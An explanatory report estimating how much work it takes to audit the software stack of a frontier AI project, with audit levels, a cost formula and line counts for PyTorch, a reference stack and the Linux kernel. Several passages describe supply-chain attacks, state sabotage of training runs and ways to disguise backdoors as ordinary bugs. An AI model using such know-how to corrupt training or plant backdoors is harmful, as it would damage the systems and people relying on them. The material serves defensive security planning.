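# How much work would it take to audit the software behind a frontier AI system?

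## What does it mean to audit an AI project's software?

A software audit is a systematic examination of code for flaws that an attacker could exploit, backdoors, or both. A backdoor is code that someone adds deliberately to give themselves or others hidden access or control. Auditing is awkward for an organisation that trains large AI models because outsiders, including open-source volunteers, cloud companies and chip makers such as NVIDIA, wrote most of the software it runs. A project's AI stack is all the software it uses to train a model and serve it to users, from application packages down to the operating system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts roughly 392 million lines of code in a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. How long it takes to audit such a stack depends mostly on which parts the audit covers and how closely the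 auditors examine them.

### The route of a training job and a user request

To run a training job, for example, an engineer writes a script, usually in Python, that describes the model, the data and the settings of the run. She submits it to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that picks free machines in the cluster and starts the job on them. On each machine, the job runs inside a container, which bundles the script with the libraries it needs so that every machine runs the same versions.

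Inside the container, the script calls PyTorch, a framework that turns the description of the model into arithmetic. PyTorch sends the heavy arithmetic to the GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI, through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general computations on its chips. A large model runs on many GPUs, which have to combine their results at every step using a communication library called NCCL. The lowest layers are the GPU driver, which passes work to the hardware, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and manages files and network connections.

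A user's request to the finished model arrives at a gateway such as Envoy, which forwards it to one version of the model. A serving engine such as vLLM runs that model on the GPUs. The layers below the serving engine (container, CUDA, driver and kernel) are nearly the same as in training. This overlap matters to an auditor because training jobs and serving systems often start from the same prebuilt NVIDIA container image, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a patch to the image changes both at once. A driver update can likewise alter both how training converges and how the served model answers.

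Most of the upper part of the stack comes in packages, units of code that a tool can download and install by name and version. If a project names PyTorch as something it needs, PyTorch is a direct dependency. The packages that PyTorch itself needs are transitive dependencies of the project, and they are installed even though the project didn't name them. The whole set of dependencies and the links between them is called the dependency tree, though it often isn't strictly a tree, since different branches can lead to the same package.

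One attack shows why a project's indirect dependencies matter. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how attackers compromised prerelease Linux builds of PyTorch without changing PyTorch's own code. They replaced torchtriton, a package those builds needed, with a malicious one on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Anyone who installed the affected builds also got the malicious package, which extracted sensitive data from their systems.

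Software size is usually measured in lines of code, meaning source lines that are neither blank nor comments. Cesarano and Monperrus also leave out generated files and copies of other projects' code. Some counts include comments and come out higher, so dividing one person's line count by another person's reading speed can mislead if the two count lines differently.

### Why a state-backed project would want an audit

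*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which sees a rival closing in on dominant AI will sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and describes an escalation from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The concern for an auditor is covert sabotage, in which hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet malware was meant to damage Iran's uranium enrichment without being detected. The paper names the software that handles faulty GPUs as one possible target. It adds that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps an attacker go unnoticed.

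The paper argues that the threat should persist because it would deter a reckless race, and it recommends that states get better at carrying it out. A project that could be targeted therefore has reason to defend itself.

A project worried about a sabotaged training run has to examine the code and machines that produce the model, because checking the finished model is not enough. With ordinary software, an independent party can detect tampering by rebuilding a program from its source and comparing the two copies bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for a trained model because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

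RAND is more specific about software supply chains. Its report covers the theft of weights, not sabotage, but malicious code that can copy weights out of a training system is often well placed to corrupt them. RAND notes that third-party code often makes up most of an organisation's code base, and doubts that CUDA, PyTorch and the rival framework TensorFlow can be reliably secure, because they are so flexible and have so many dependencies. The AI software incidents it lists are mostly thefts of data or computing power. They show that attackers can get in through the software supply chain, but the argument that a state would do so to sabotage a training run rests on motive and capability.

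RAND groups its remedies into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. At level 1, an organisation checks the reputation of software before adopting it. Level 3 adds an inventory of all software. At level 4, only approved programs may run, and all software must meet a published standard for the security of its build process. Level 5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, also strictly limits who may supply software, for example to the organisation's own developers or an extremely reliable source.

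So the top level relies on choosing who writes the software. That is hard for a project that depends on Linux and PyTorch, which have thousands of authors, and an audit is the obvious substitute for trusting them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for that level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, lists supply chain verification among the items that organisations should plan now even if they won't need them for years.

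### Four levels of audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four kinds of work, with very different costs.

The lightest audit is an inventory, in which the auditor lists every component with its version and looks each one up in public databases of known flaws. Such a list is called a software bill of materials. The assumption behind it, according to the British defence think tank RUSI, is that buyers who can see a product's components notice their exposure faster. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and their dependencies, and the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries later backed the same approach.

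Tools can compile most of an inventory, but an inventory reveals only flaws that somebody has already reported, and it has gaps. A container image can combine several older images and packages from several sources, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single file lists everything in the image. Their own dependency map shows only links that package managers can trace, so it leaves out the link to a GPU driver that loads when the job starts and the link between a container and the Linux kernel it uses.

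In a single reading, one reviewer, human or machine, goes through every line in scope once and notes whatever looks wrong. This can find flaws that nobody has reported, but it is poor at finding flaws that can't be seen in any single file. For example, a function may be safe as long as its callers check the length of their input, and a caller that skips the check may be in another package by another author.

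In an adversarial security audit, the auditors begin by deciding who might attack and what that attacker would want. They then trace how outside data could reach sensitive code, run the program on malformed input and try to build a working attack. They return to the same code several times. A thorough team also checks that the program the project installs was built from the source code the team read.

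Formal proof is the most demanding kind of audit. Specialists specify exactly what the code should do, then write a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input. A computer checks the proof. The proof rules out whole classes of error, but only those the specification covers, and it usually assumes that the compiler or the hardware works correctly. For level 5, RAND lists formal verification of key hardware components in the system that stores the weights, which is a much smaller task than verifying a whole stack.

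### Accidental flaws and planted backdoors

Auditors look for two kinds of problem. The first is the accidental flaw, a mistake that a programmer made without meaning harm and so did not try to hide. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, which let attackers run their own code on TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, and LeftoverLocals, which let one process read data that another had left in a GPU's memory.

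Someone planting a backdoor expects the code to be reviewed, so they can make the backdoor look like an ordinary mistake or spread it over several changes that each seem harmless. They can also leave the source code clean and add the backdoor when the package is built, as in the early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to AI models. A reviewer with a good record on accidental flaws may do much worse against someone who has studied how reviewers work. Recall, the share of the flaws present that a review finds, should therefore be measured separately for accidental flaws and backdoors.

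A rival state can exploit an accidental bug in a GPU library as effectively as a deliberate backdoor, and it doesn't have to plant the bug. It may not even need access to the project's machines, because code that gets a sum slightly wrong whenever GPUs combine their results could spoil a training run. Many security tools search for memory errors or leaked passwords, so they could miss this kind of error.

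A software audit does not cover the model's weights. People can read a script or a container recipe and work out what it does, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, inspecting a set of weights does not reveal how the model will behave. Even a perfect audit of the surrounding code would miss a backdoor trained into the model.

### The estimate as a formula

The hours in an audit go into reading code and into checking what the reading turned up:

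*Hours = sum over components of (lines × share in scope × number of readings ÷ review rate) + (reported findings × hours of triage per finding)*

A component can be a package, a driver or the kernel. The share in scope is the fraction of its lines that anyone needs to read, which may exclude tests or support for hardware the project does not own. To meet RAND's level 4, organisations should reduce this share by shrinking the exposed surface until people can review what remains thoroughly, often by hand. The review rate is the number of lines that one person or system examines per hour.

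Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. False alarms take time to triage too, so the lower the precision (the share of reported findings that are real flaws), the more of that time is wasted. Repairing the flaws would be additional work.

Suppose a package has 20,000 lines and a fifth of them are tests, which leaves 16,000 lines in scope. The other inputs below, including three hours of triage per finding, are also assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

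| Level of audit | Readings | Lines per hour | Reading hours | Findings | Triage hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0 | – | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Single reading | 1 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Adversarial audit | 2 | 100 | 320 | 40 | 120 | 440 |

The same package takes 15 or 440 hours to audit, depending on what the client means by "audit". The formula does not fit formal proof well, because the hours go into writing the specification and the proof, and reading speed is a poor predictor of how long either takes.

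Code also changes after the audit. Churn is the number of lines that developers add, change or remove over a period. Removals count because deleting a safety check can create a vulnerability. Suppose the package has a churn of 5,000 lines a year, of which 4,000 are in scope. Reading those 4,000 lines to the adversarial standard takes 80 hours. If the rate of findings is the same as before, the review produces ten findings, which take 30 hours to triage. The yearly term is then 110 hours for as long as the project keeps updating the package. A project can avoid this work by freezing the version it uses, but it then misses the fixes in later versions.

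Faster reviewers reduce the reading time in the formula, but not the time needed to triage each finding. If an AI system did both readings in the adversarial audit at 20,000 lines an hour, again an assumed figure, reading would fall from 320 hours to 1.6. If it reported the same 40 findings and people still checked each one, triage would stay at 120 hours, and the total would fall from 440 hours to about 122. If it reported 400 findings, most of them false alarms, triage would take 1,200 hours, and the audit would take nearly three times as long as the original 440 hours.

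## How many packages and lines of code does an AI stack contain?

The number of lines to audit depends on which projects belong to the stack. The broadest published count is 392 million lines, in the 48-project reference stack of Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. That stack includes far more software than a company needs to train a model, but it omits some of the code that runs closest to the GPUs. A smaller stack built around PyTorch has roughly 8 million lines, although most of that figure is based on assumptions.

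### How the KTH researchers chose and measured the projects

Cesarano and Monperrus began with the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as coordinating training runs, storing finished models or searching documents by similarity of meaning. For each job, they listed candidate open-source projects, with help from a large language model that suggested names and references. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog or a paper about a working system, confirmed its use in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project, and chose a specific released version of each project so that others could repeat the measurement.

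The 48 projects form a plausible stack, not any one company's system, and Cesarano and Monperrus call it representative rather than exhaustive. The evidence for a scheduler may come from one lab's blog and the evidence for a search tool from another firm's paper, so the projects may never have run together. Checking the language model's references removes bad suggestions, but it can't add a widely used project that nobody suggested.

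The researchers next had to find out what each project installs. Gao, He and colleagues (2023) explain how this works for Python in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*. A package's metadata lists the other packages it needs, each with an optional range of acceptable versions. An installer picks a version of each one, reads that version's list, and repeats the process until no new packages appear. For example, PyTorch's list includes a text-template package called Jinja2, and Jinja2's list includes MarkupSafe.

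Cesarano and Monperrus followed such lists in six ecosystems: PyPI for Python, Go modules for Go, Cargo for Rust, npm for JavaScript, and Maven and Gradle, mainly for Java and related languages. They did not look for lists in folders of tests, examples or benchmarks. C and C++ have no single standard package manager, so for projects in those languages they recorded only the direct dependencies named in the build files.

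The paper's line counts come from a program called scc. The paper reports skipping test folders only in the search for dependencies, so the line totals probably include tests, which can make up a large share of the code in a mature project.

### What they found

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of their own code, in languages including Python, C, C++, Go, Java, Scala and Rust. The packages they depend on contain almost four times as many.

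| Part of the reference stack | Number | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen projects | 48 | 82.6 million |
| Packages they pull in | 11,508 | 309 million |
| Total | – | about 392 million |

An organisation that chose these 48 projects would therefore have chosen about a fifth of the code it runs. The rest would be dependencies chosen by other people, often volunteers on unrelated projects.

The projects declare 4,664 packages between them, an average of 97 each. Cesarano and Monperrus do not make it entirely clear whether the 11,508 includes these. They call the 11,508 the transitive closure of the projects, a term that normally covers both direct and indirect dependencies, but elsewhere they list 4,664 direct and 11,508 transitive packages as if they were separate groups. Adding the two would give 16,172 but would probably count many packages twice, so 11,508 is the safer figure for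 the number of packages to audit.

The 11,508 packages contain 309 million lines, an average of about 27,000 each. This average is useful for estimating the size of a large group of packages, but individual packages can differ greatly from it. NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers, is far larger, and filelock, which stops two programs from writing to the same file at once, is far smaller.

The code is also unevenly spread across the stack. Cesarano and Monperrus sort the projects into four layers: data, training, serving, and the shared infrastructure that the other three run on. The shared layer holds 51 million of the 82.6 million direct lines and brings in most of the indirect packages. It includes software that few people would call AI software, such as container tools, build systems and log collectors.

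### What a training project could leave out

Some jobs in the KTH stack matter little to someone who only wants to train a model. They include labelling data by hand, fetching documents for a finished model to read, linking prompts into chains and filtering the model's answers. A team that already has its training data in order can do without most of these jobs during training, though it may want some of them when it starts serving users.

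The data, training and serving layers together contain only 31.6 million direct lines, so a team that left out every data and serving tool would remove fewer than that many lines, plus any packages that only those tools need. Larger cuts would have to come from the shared layer. How much a team could cut there depends partly on whether the 51 million lines include the Linux kernel.

The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. Cesarano and Monperrus describe it as part of the base of the shared layer, but they don't state in the text of their paper whether it is one of the 48 measured projects. If it is, it could account for a large part of the 51 million lines, and a team that runs Linux can't drop it. If it isn't, the 51 million lines belong to container, build and monitoring tools, and a team with a simpler cluster could do without many of them. The project list is on the paper's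 web dashboard, and anyone adding a separate figure for the kernel to the 392 million would need to check it to avoid counting the kernel twice.

Optional packages may also inflate the total. A Python project can declare extra dependencies that a user installs only for a particular feature, such as support for a specific database. Cesarano and Monperrus don't say whether they included these. The average of 97 declared packages per project suggests that some lists contain more than the required packages, though part of that average has another explanation, because a Go project's manifest normally names indirect dependencies along with direct ones.

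The code in a project's repository also differs from the code that a user installs. Gao and colleagues inspected 100 Python packages from an earlier study that had traced dependencies through repositories. In 27 of them, the repository's code imported software that the installable package did not require, because developers often leave test and example files out of the package they publish. The KTH researchers skipped test folders when they searched for dependencies, which should remove much of this error from the package count. The line count would still be inflated if it includes the tests.

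Duplicates are harder to judge. The 48 projects use one another, so a project such as PyTorch could appear once as a chosen project and again as a dependency. Two projects may also need different versions of the same package. An auditor would have to check both versions but not read the shared lines twice. Cesarano and Monperrus don't describe how they handled either case.

### What the count misses

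The biggest known omission is in C and C++. If a C or C++ project uses a compression library, the KTH method can find that library in the build files, but not anything the library itself depends on. Much of the code that does arithmetic on GPUs or moves data between machines is written in these languages, which leave memory management largely to the programmer and so make memory errors easy to introduce. The count is therefore least complete for code that a security auditor would often want to check first.

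Excluding bundled copies from the line count makes this worse. C and C++ developers often copy another project's source code into their own repository so that everything builds together. Ignoring the copy is sensible if the original is counted elsewhere. But if the original is an indirect C or C++ dependency, the method never reaches it, so the code isn't counted at all. Excluding generated files causes a similar but smaller problem, because programs still run the generated code, and an attacker could alter a file after a tool has produced it.

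Closed software is missing too, because outsiders can't count its lines. PyTorch's PyPI page names three libraries that PyTorch uses for speed: Intel's MKL, and NVIDIA's cuDNN and NCCL. NCCL is open source, but Intel and NVIDIA distribute MKL and cuDNN as binaries, so an outside auditor can test or disassemble them but can't read the source code without the owner's permission.

A training project could probably drop many millions of lines of monitoring and data software from the KTH total and still have to add low-level libraries that are not in it. These corrections don't neatly cancel out, and without the list of projects and a layer-by-layer breakdown of the 309 million indirect lines, subtracting a percentage from 392 million would be guesswork. Adding up the code in the few projects that a training run plainly needs is more informative.

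### Counting PyTorch

In a recent count, PyTorch version 2.12.0 had 834,319 lines of C and C++, or 920,576 with the code written for GPUs. The count comes from OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, a web page that compares PyTorch with OpenNN, a much smaller neural-network library in C++. About half of the C and C++ is in a folder called aten, which holds the operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers that models consist of. Most of the rest connects those operations to Python and computes the gradients needed for training.

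OpenNN's developers have an interest in making PyTorch look large, but their choices about scope mostly lowered the count. They left out tests, third-party code and all of PyTorch's Python code. They also name the version, the folders and the counting tool, cloc, so anyone can repeat the count. The only visible error is that the four folders add up to 834,322 lines, three more than the stated total.

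An older count suggests how much the missing Python might matter. *Flashlight* (2022), a paper about another small framework, reports about 1.8 million lines for PyTorch, counting Python, build files, C, C++ and GPU code in what the paper treats as the core parts of the framework. It also reports 924,000 lines for PyTorch without its tensor library. That figure is close to OpenNN's 920,576 only by coincidence, since OpenNN's figure includes the tensor code and excludes Python.

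The two sources disagree about whether TensorFlow or PyTorch is larger. OpenNN puts TensorFlow at 1.79 million lines, more than twice its figure for PyTorch. *Flashlight* puts TensorFlow at 1.3 million and PyTorch at 1.8 million. Four years of development may explain some of the difference, but which folders and languages were counted probably explains more. An auditor would have to read the Python, because much of the logic that splits a training run across GPUs is written in it. That makes *Flashlight*'s 1.8 million the better rough figure for PyTorch, even though it is old and comes from a competitor.

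Installing PyTorch brings in few packages. OpenNN's *Dependencies & install friction* reports that a fresh installation of version 2.12.0 without GPU support contains 12 packages, including PyTorch itself and the installation tools pip and setuptools. They contain 21,755 files and take up 946 MB. TensorFlow needs 33 packages. A version of PyTorch that can use NVIDIA's GPUs adds NVIDIA packages that OpenNN did not count, so 12 is a minimum for a project that trains large models.

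Most of those 946 MB are not readable source code. PyTorch's developers publish the library on PyPI as prebuilt files, and one version 2.15.0 file for an ordinary Linux server is about 539 MB. None of the files in that release has provenance metadata, a verifiable record of where a file came from and who built or published it. So someone who has read all 1.8 million lines can't tell from PyPI whether the file they download was built from them.

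A careful project can avoid the gap between PyTorch's source code and its download by building PyTorch from source. It then needs a modern C++ compiler and may need extra libraries such as MAGMA, which does linear algebra on GPUs. Those tools can alter the finished program, so they add to the stack that has to be audited.

### The rest of a small stack

A large training run also needs NCCL and a training library that spreads the model over thousands of GPUs and saves the run's progress. It needs Triton, a language and compiler that PyTorch can use to produce fast GPU code. Serving the finished model takes an engine such as vLLM.

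The choice of training library affects how much code an auditor has to review. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes a training library built directly on PyTorch and compares its size with that of two established alternatives, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. It credits the library's modular design with a significantly smaller code base, although the library supports several ways of dividing a model among GPUs. As with OpenNN and Flashlight, the comparison comes from developers with an interest in making their own software look compact. Still, a library that relies on PyTorch for the difficult parts adds less new code to an audit that already covers PyTorch.

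Triton, NCCL, vLLM and the main training libraries are all open source, so auditors can count the lines in the exact versions in use in a few minutes. A rough placeholder of 250,000 lines for each of these four components adds a million lines, though their actual sizes will vary. Triton also builds on LLVM, a much larger compiler project that needs its own count.

The packages that these projects install are a bigger source of uncertainty. PyTorch's short list is unusual. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that the 100 most popular open-source AI projects on GitHub had an average of 208 direct and indirect dependencies, and that one in five had more than 500. These figures are second-hand, from ReversingLabs, another security company. Both companies sell tools for managing dependencies, and the figures cover all kinds of AI projects. Still, a serving engine has to handle web requests,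 many model formats and several types of hardware, so the small stack as a whole is more likely to have hundreds of packages than PyTorch's dozen.

Gao and colleagues traced every PyPI package that depends on PyTorch or TensorFlow, directly or through other packages, using a copy of the index's records from November 2021, when it held 354,636 packages. An auditor wants to know the reverse, which packages PyTorch depends on, but the study becomes relevant once a team also installs packages that other people have built on PyTorch.

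Gao and colleagues divided these packages into clusters with many internal links. Of the packages that depend on PyTorch, 93 percent were in clusters with the more complicated shapes, where a small number of central packages support most of the others. They recommend prioritizing these central packages for security work. This structure helps auditors somewhat, because a careful review of one widely shared package covers part of the dependency tree of many others. They also found that some developers had shrunk their packages' dependency trees by removing PyTorch, most often to simplify the package and make the installation smaller.

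They also observed that about a third of the packages on PyPI did not declare a code repository in their metadata. An auditor has to find the source of such a package some other way or work from the files its developers published. If the proportion still holds and also applies to the packages that AI projects use, an audit of 200 packages could require dozens of these searches.

### A lean stack and a broad stack

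These figures give a rough total for a lean stack, meaning the five core projects and the packages they install. The total is 200 packages, close to the average that ReversingLabs cites, multiplied by the average length of an indirect package in the KTH count.

| Part of the lean stack | Lines of code | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1.8 million | Measured in 2022 (*Flashlight*) |
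| Training library, Triton, NCCL and vLLM | 1.0 million | Assumed: 250,000 each |
| 200 other packages | 5.4 million | Arithmetic: assumed number × KTH average of 27,000 |
| Total | 8.2 million | – |

Only the PyTorch figure is a direct measurement of the software in question. The total depends mostly on the number of packages. It would fall to about 3 million lines with only the 11 packages that accompany PyTorch in OpenNN's installation, and rise to about 16 million with 500 packages. Doubling the allowance for the training library, Triton, NCCL and vLLM would add only 1 million lines. To get a better estimate, a project should therefore start by listing the packages its serving engine installs, which takes very little time compared with reading any of the code.

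The broad stack is the KTH reference stack as published. It has 392 million lines of code, nearly 50 times as many as the lean stack. The lean stack suits a project that wants to protect the core of training and serving and is willing to isolate or do without everything else. A company that runs a full commercial service, with data pipelines, document search and monitoring, has a stack closer to the broad one.

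Neither describes the software of an actual frontier laboratory. The laboratories don't publish full lists of their dependencies or the size of their internal code. A laboratory may have replaced the scheduler, the training library or the serving engine with its own version, which would mean less outside code and more code for its own staff to review. It may also train with JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, in which case the largest item in the lean stack would be different. A laboratory could get its own figures by running the same counting tools on its systems.

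| | Lean stack | Broad stack |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | PyTorch, one large-scale training library, Triton, NCCL, vLLM and the packages they install | The 48 KTH projects for data, training, serving and shared infrastructure, and the packages they pull in |
| What it leaves out | The operating system, LLVM and other compilers, GPU drivers, closed libraries, cluster and data tools, in-house code | Indirect C and C++ dependencies, bundled copies, generated files, closed software, in-house code |
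| Linux kernel | Not included | Possibly included; check the project list before adding it |
| Packages | About 200 (assumed) | 11,508 (measured) |
| Lines of code | About 8 million, with a range of 3 to 16 million (mostly assumed) | About 392 million (measured) |

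## How much code lies in the operating system, compilers and GPU drivers?

The lean stack of about 8 million lines excludes the operating system, the compilers and the GPU drivers. The Linux kernel has about 32 million lines, four times as many as the lean stack, although roughly an eighth are machine-generated tables for AMD's graphics chips. Compilers, system libraries and cluster software might add another 14 million, but that estimate rests on assumptions. These figures exclude NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware, whose lines nobody outside the company can count.

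### The size of the Linux kernel

On 30 June 2026, sk ran four counting programs on the same copy of the first release candidate, or test version, of Linux 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). The final version followed on 16 August (Whittaker, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling*).

| Program | Files it counts | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
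| wc | Every file | 43.18 million | – |
| tokei | Recognised source files | 42.58 million | 32.36 million |
| scc | Recognised source files | 42.58 million | 32.45 million |
| cloc | Recognised source files, without Device Tree | 40.42 million | 30.51 million |

The first program, wc, counts line breaks, so its total includes certificates, images and other files that contain no source code. The other three sort files by language and separate code from comments and blank lines. Among these three, most of the gap between cloc's total and the other two comes from Device Tree files, which describe the hardware on a particular board. When sk made cloc treat these files as C, its total rose by about 2.1 million lines and nearly matched the other two.

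The researchers at KTH counted their reference stack with scc, so the comparable figure for the kernel is 32.45 million lines. If the kernel isn't among their 48 projects, adding it brings the broad stack from 392 million lines to about 424 million. Adding the headline figure of 43 million instead would include more than 10 million comments, blank lines and non-source lines, more than the whole lean stack. If the kernel is among the 48, it could make up about 64 percent of the 51 million lines in the shared infrastructure layer.

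Even a code-only count includes some lines that never run. In the cloc results, about 1.6 million of the 30.5 million lines are documentation, JSON data tables and YAML hardware descriptions. About 28.4 million are in the languages used to build the kernel itself. Of these, 19.6 million are in C source files and 8.4 million are in C header files, which hold definitions that several source files share. The rest are in assembly and Rust.

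Counting programs also sometimes misclassify files. The same cloc run reported 95 lines of Clojure, which the kernel doesn't use. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026), written by an editor at the Linux publication LWN, attributes this to cloc labeling test configuration files as Clojure. The error is small, but an auditor working out which languages a review team must read should check the small entries by hand.

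### Why the kernel reached 40 million lines twice

At the start of 2025, version 6.13 of Linux had 39,819,522 lines, including comments, blank lines, documentation and build files (Leemhuis, *Zahlen, bitte! Linux*, Heise, 2025). The first release candidate of 6.14 had 40,063,856, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025).

In April 2026, the Linux news site Phoronix reported that the kernel was about to pass the same mark. It counted 39,621,378 lines in version 7.0 and 39,880,636 in the unfinished version 7.1, according to figures reproduced by SoylentNews. Phoronix used cloc, which also counts comments and blank lines but leaves out Device Tree files and other files it doesn't recognise.

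Linux grew over the 15 months between the two reports, although comparing their figures makes it look as if it shrank slightly. A count of every line in the finished version 7.1 gives 42.6 million, about 2.8 million more than Heise's figure for 6.13. By a code-only count, 7.1 had just passed 30 million lines in April 2026. All of these figures are compatible, and the spread between them comes from the counting rule.

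One figure for Linux 7.2 can't be explained this way. Phoronix published a cloc total of 43,898,743 lines in more than 108,000 files, according to IlSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe*. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* also gives a cloc total above 43 million. But the Phoronix total is higher than wc's count of every line in every file, which a cloc total shouldn't exceed. In sk's clean copy, cloc found only 94,718 text files. The most likely explanation is that the folder Phoronix measured held extra files, perhaps left over from building the kernel.

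Later counts support the lower figure. ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin* gives 40.42 million lines for version 7.2, the same as sk's cloc run. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* gives 41.02 million for 7.3, so the kernel would have lost almost 3 million lines if the higher figure were right. An audit plan based on that figure would have included about 3 million lines too many. An auditor can avoid this error by downloading a clean copy and recording the exact version, counting program and settings with the result.

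The choice of version matters too. Servers often run a long-term support release, which receives fixes for years without new features. The day after the first 7.4 release candidate appeared, the maintainer of the stable kernels said he was planning on 7.3 as the next such release, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, had expected it to be 7.4. Version 7.3 has 30.96 million lines of code by the cloc count.

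### Drivers, architecture code and the core

Most of the kernel is support for particular hardware. Ac6's *Linux v6.6*, a listing of an older version, gives the size of each directory.

| Directory in Linux 6.6 | What it holds | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| drivers | Support for individual devices | 22.94 million | 17.63 million |
| arch | Code for each family of processors | 4.16 million | 3.18 million |
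| fs | File systems | 1.51 million | 1.08 million |
| include | Shared definitions | 1.25 million | 0.77 million |
| kernel | Scheduling, processes, locks and timers | 0.47 million | 0.30 million |
| lib | General-purpose routines | 0.24 million | 0.18 million |
| crypto | Encryption | 0.11 million | 0.09 million |

The drivers contain 58 times as much code as the directory named "kernel", which holds the system's central code. By version 6.13, Leemhuis put the drivers at around 25 million lines and the architecture code at almost 4.4 million. Only 493,010 lines of the architecture code were for x86, the family that includes Intel's and AMD's server processors. Memory management and networking have separate directories, so the core of the system is larger than the "kernel" row alone, but still a small part of the whole.

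The small core deserves more attention per line than the drivers. Every program on every machine depends on it, while a flaw in a driver usually matters only where the device or feature it supports is in use. A server also compiles and loads only a fraction of the drivers, so the full count is an upper limit on what an auditor has to read.

### AMD's graphics driver

The largest driver in the kernel is AMD's. Its directory holds the AMDGPU graphics driver, the code for displays, and AMDKFD, which lets programs use the same chips for general computation. 凤凰网's *Linux 7.3-rc1代码逼近4100万行！AMDGPU驱动独占16%、超650万行* (2026), a Chinese report, gives 6.35 million lines for Linux 7.2 and 6.52 million for the first release candidate of 7.3, or about 16 percent of the kernel.

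Most of this consists of register definitions. A register is a small storage location inside the chip that the driver reads or writes to control the hardware. For each register, AMD publishes a named constant that gives its address, and other constants that give the bits used for each setting, such as a clock speed or a display mode. The definitions are long because each constant takes its own line, a modern GPU has a great many registers, and software generates a full set for each new GPU generation.

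According to a Phoronix forum post written from AMD's side, the company includes definitions for nearly all registers, whether or not the driver uses them. It also keeps separate files for different products instead of merging the definitions they share. According to the post, these files don't make the finished driver any larger, because the compiler ignores constants that no code refers to. The unused constants serve mainly as documentation.

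About 4.4 million of the 6.05 million lines in AMD's GPU drivers in Linux 7.0's first release candidate are generated, according to Root.cz's *AMDGPU s AMDKFD přesahují 6 miliónů řádků zdrojového kódu*. That leaves about 1.65 million lines, or 27 percent. A year earlier, Leemhuis gave a higher figure for AMD's header files, about 5 million lines, so the split between generated and hand-written files varies by source.

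These totals include comments and blank lines. A file listing hosted by the University of Waterloo covers the copy of AMD's driver in OpenBSD, another operating system. Code makes up 89 percent of the 3.79 million lines in that copy's folder of register definitions. If the same share holds in Linux 7.0, the generated files contain about 3.9 million lines of code. The driver has 5.2 million in all, which would leave about 1.3 million in the other files. An auditor who included the generated files would overestimate the reading in this directory about fourfold.

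Header files contain little of the Linux 7.2 kernel's logic, according to scc, a program that estimates code complexity by counting branches and loops. It found one for roughly every 8 lines of code in C source files and one for about every 127 lines in header files. Header files account for 30 percent of the kernel's C code but only 2.5 percent of the branches and loops it counted.

A person reading register definitions line by line would find almost no errors, because a wrong address looks like a right one. A script can check some of the definitions quickly. For example, one constant may give the position of a setting within a register while another marks the bits it occupies, and the script can test whether the two agree. To check an address itself, the auditor has to get AMD's own description of the chip from the company and compare the two. The auditor can also use a tool to list the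 constants that the driver uses and check only those.

The AMD register definitions are worth some checking because they are so tedious that few people read them. Such definitions made up a third of the changes in the first release candidate of Linux 7.4, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, told readers of his announcement to "Just ignore the noise", as Larabel reports. That is sensible advice for most developers, but an attacker who altered one address that the driver uses might make it write to the wrong place in the hardware. A project that runs only NVIDIA GPUs can leave the whole directory out of its kernel.

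### Compilers, libraries and cluster software

A compiler turns source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Linux distributions usually build the kernel with GCC, while Triton and parts of PyTorch's GPU support rely on LLVM, so a project may depend on both. They belong in the audit because a compiler can alter the program it builds.

The C library, usually glibc on a Linux server, sits between ordinary programs and the kernel and handles tasks such as allocating memory and opening files. Replacing it with a smaller library would shorten the audit, but NVIDIA's Linux libraries and PyTorch's standard Linux downloads are built for glibc. CPython runs Python code. The scheduler and the container runtime sit above these. The container runtime starts each container and separates it from the others.

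The sizes below are rounded estimates for late 2026, not measured counts. They exclude large test suites where possible. This matters most for the compilers, whose tests can be as large as the compilers themselves.

| Component | Assumed lines of code | In the KTH reference stack? |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | 5 million | Check the project list |
| LLVM | 5 million | Check the project list |
| glibc | 1 million | Probably not |
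| CPython | 1 million | Probably not |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 1 million | Probably not |
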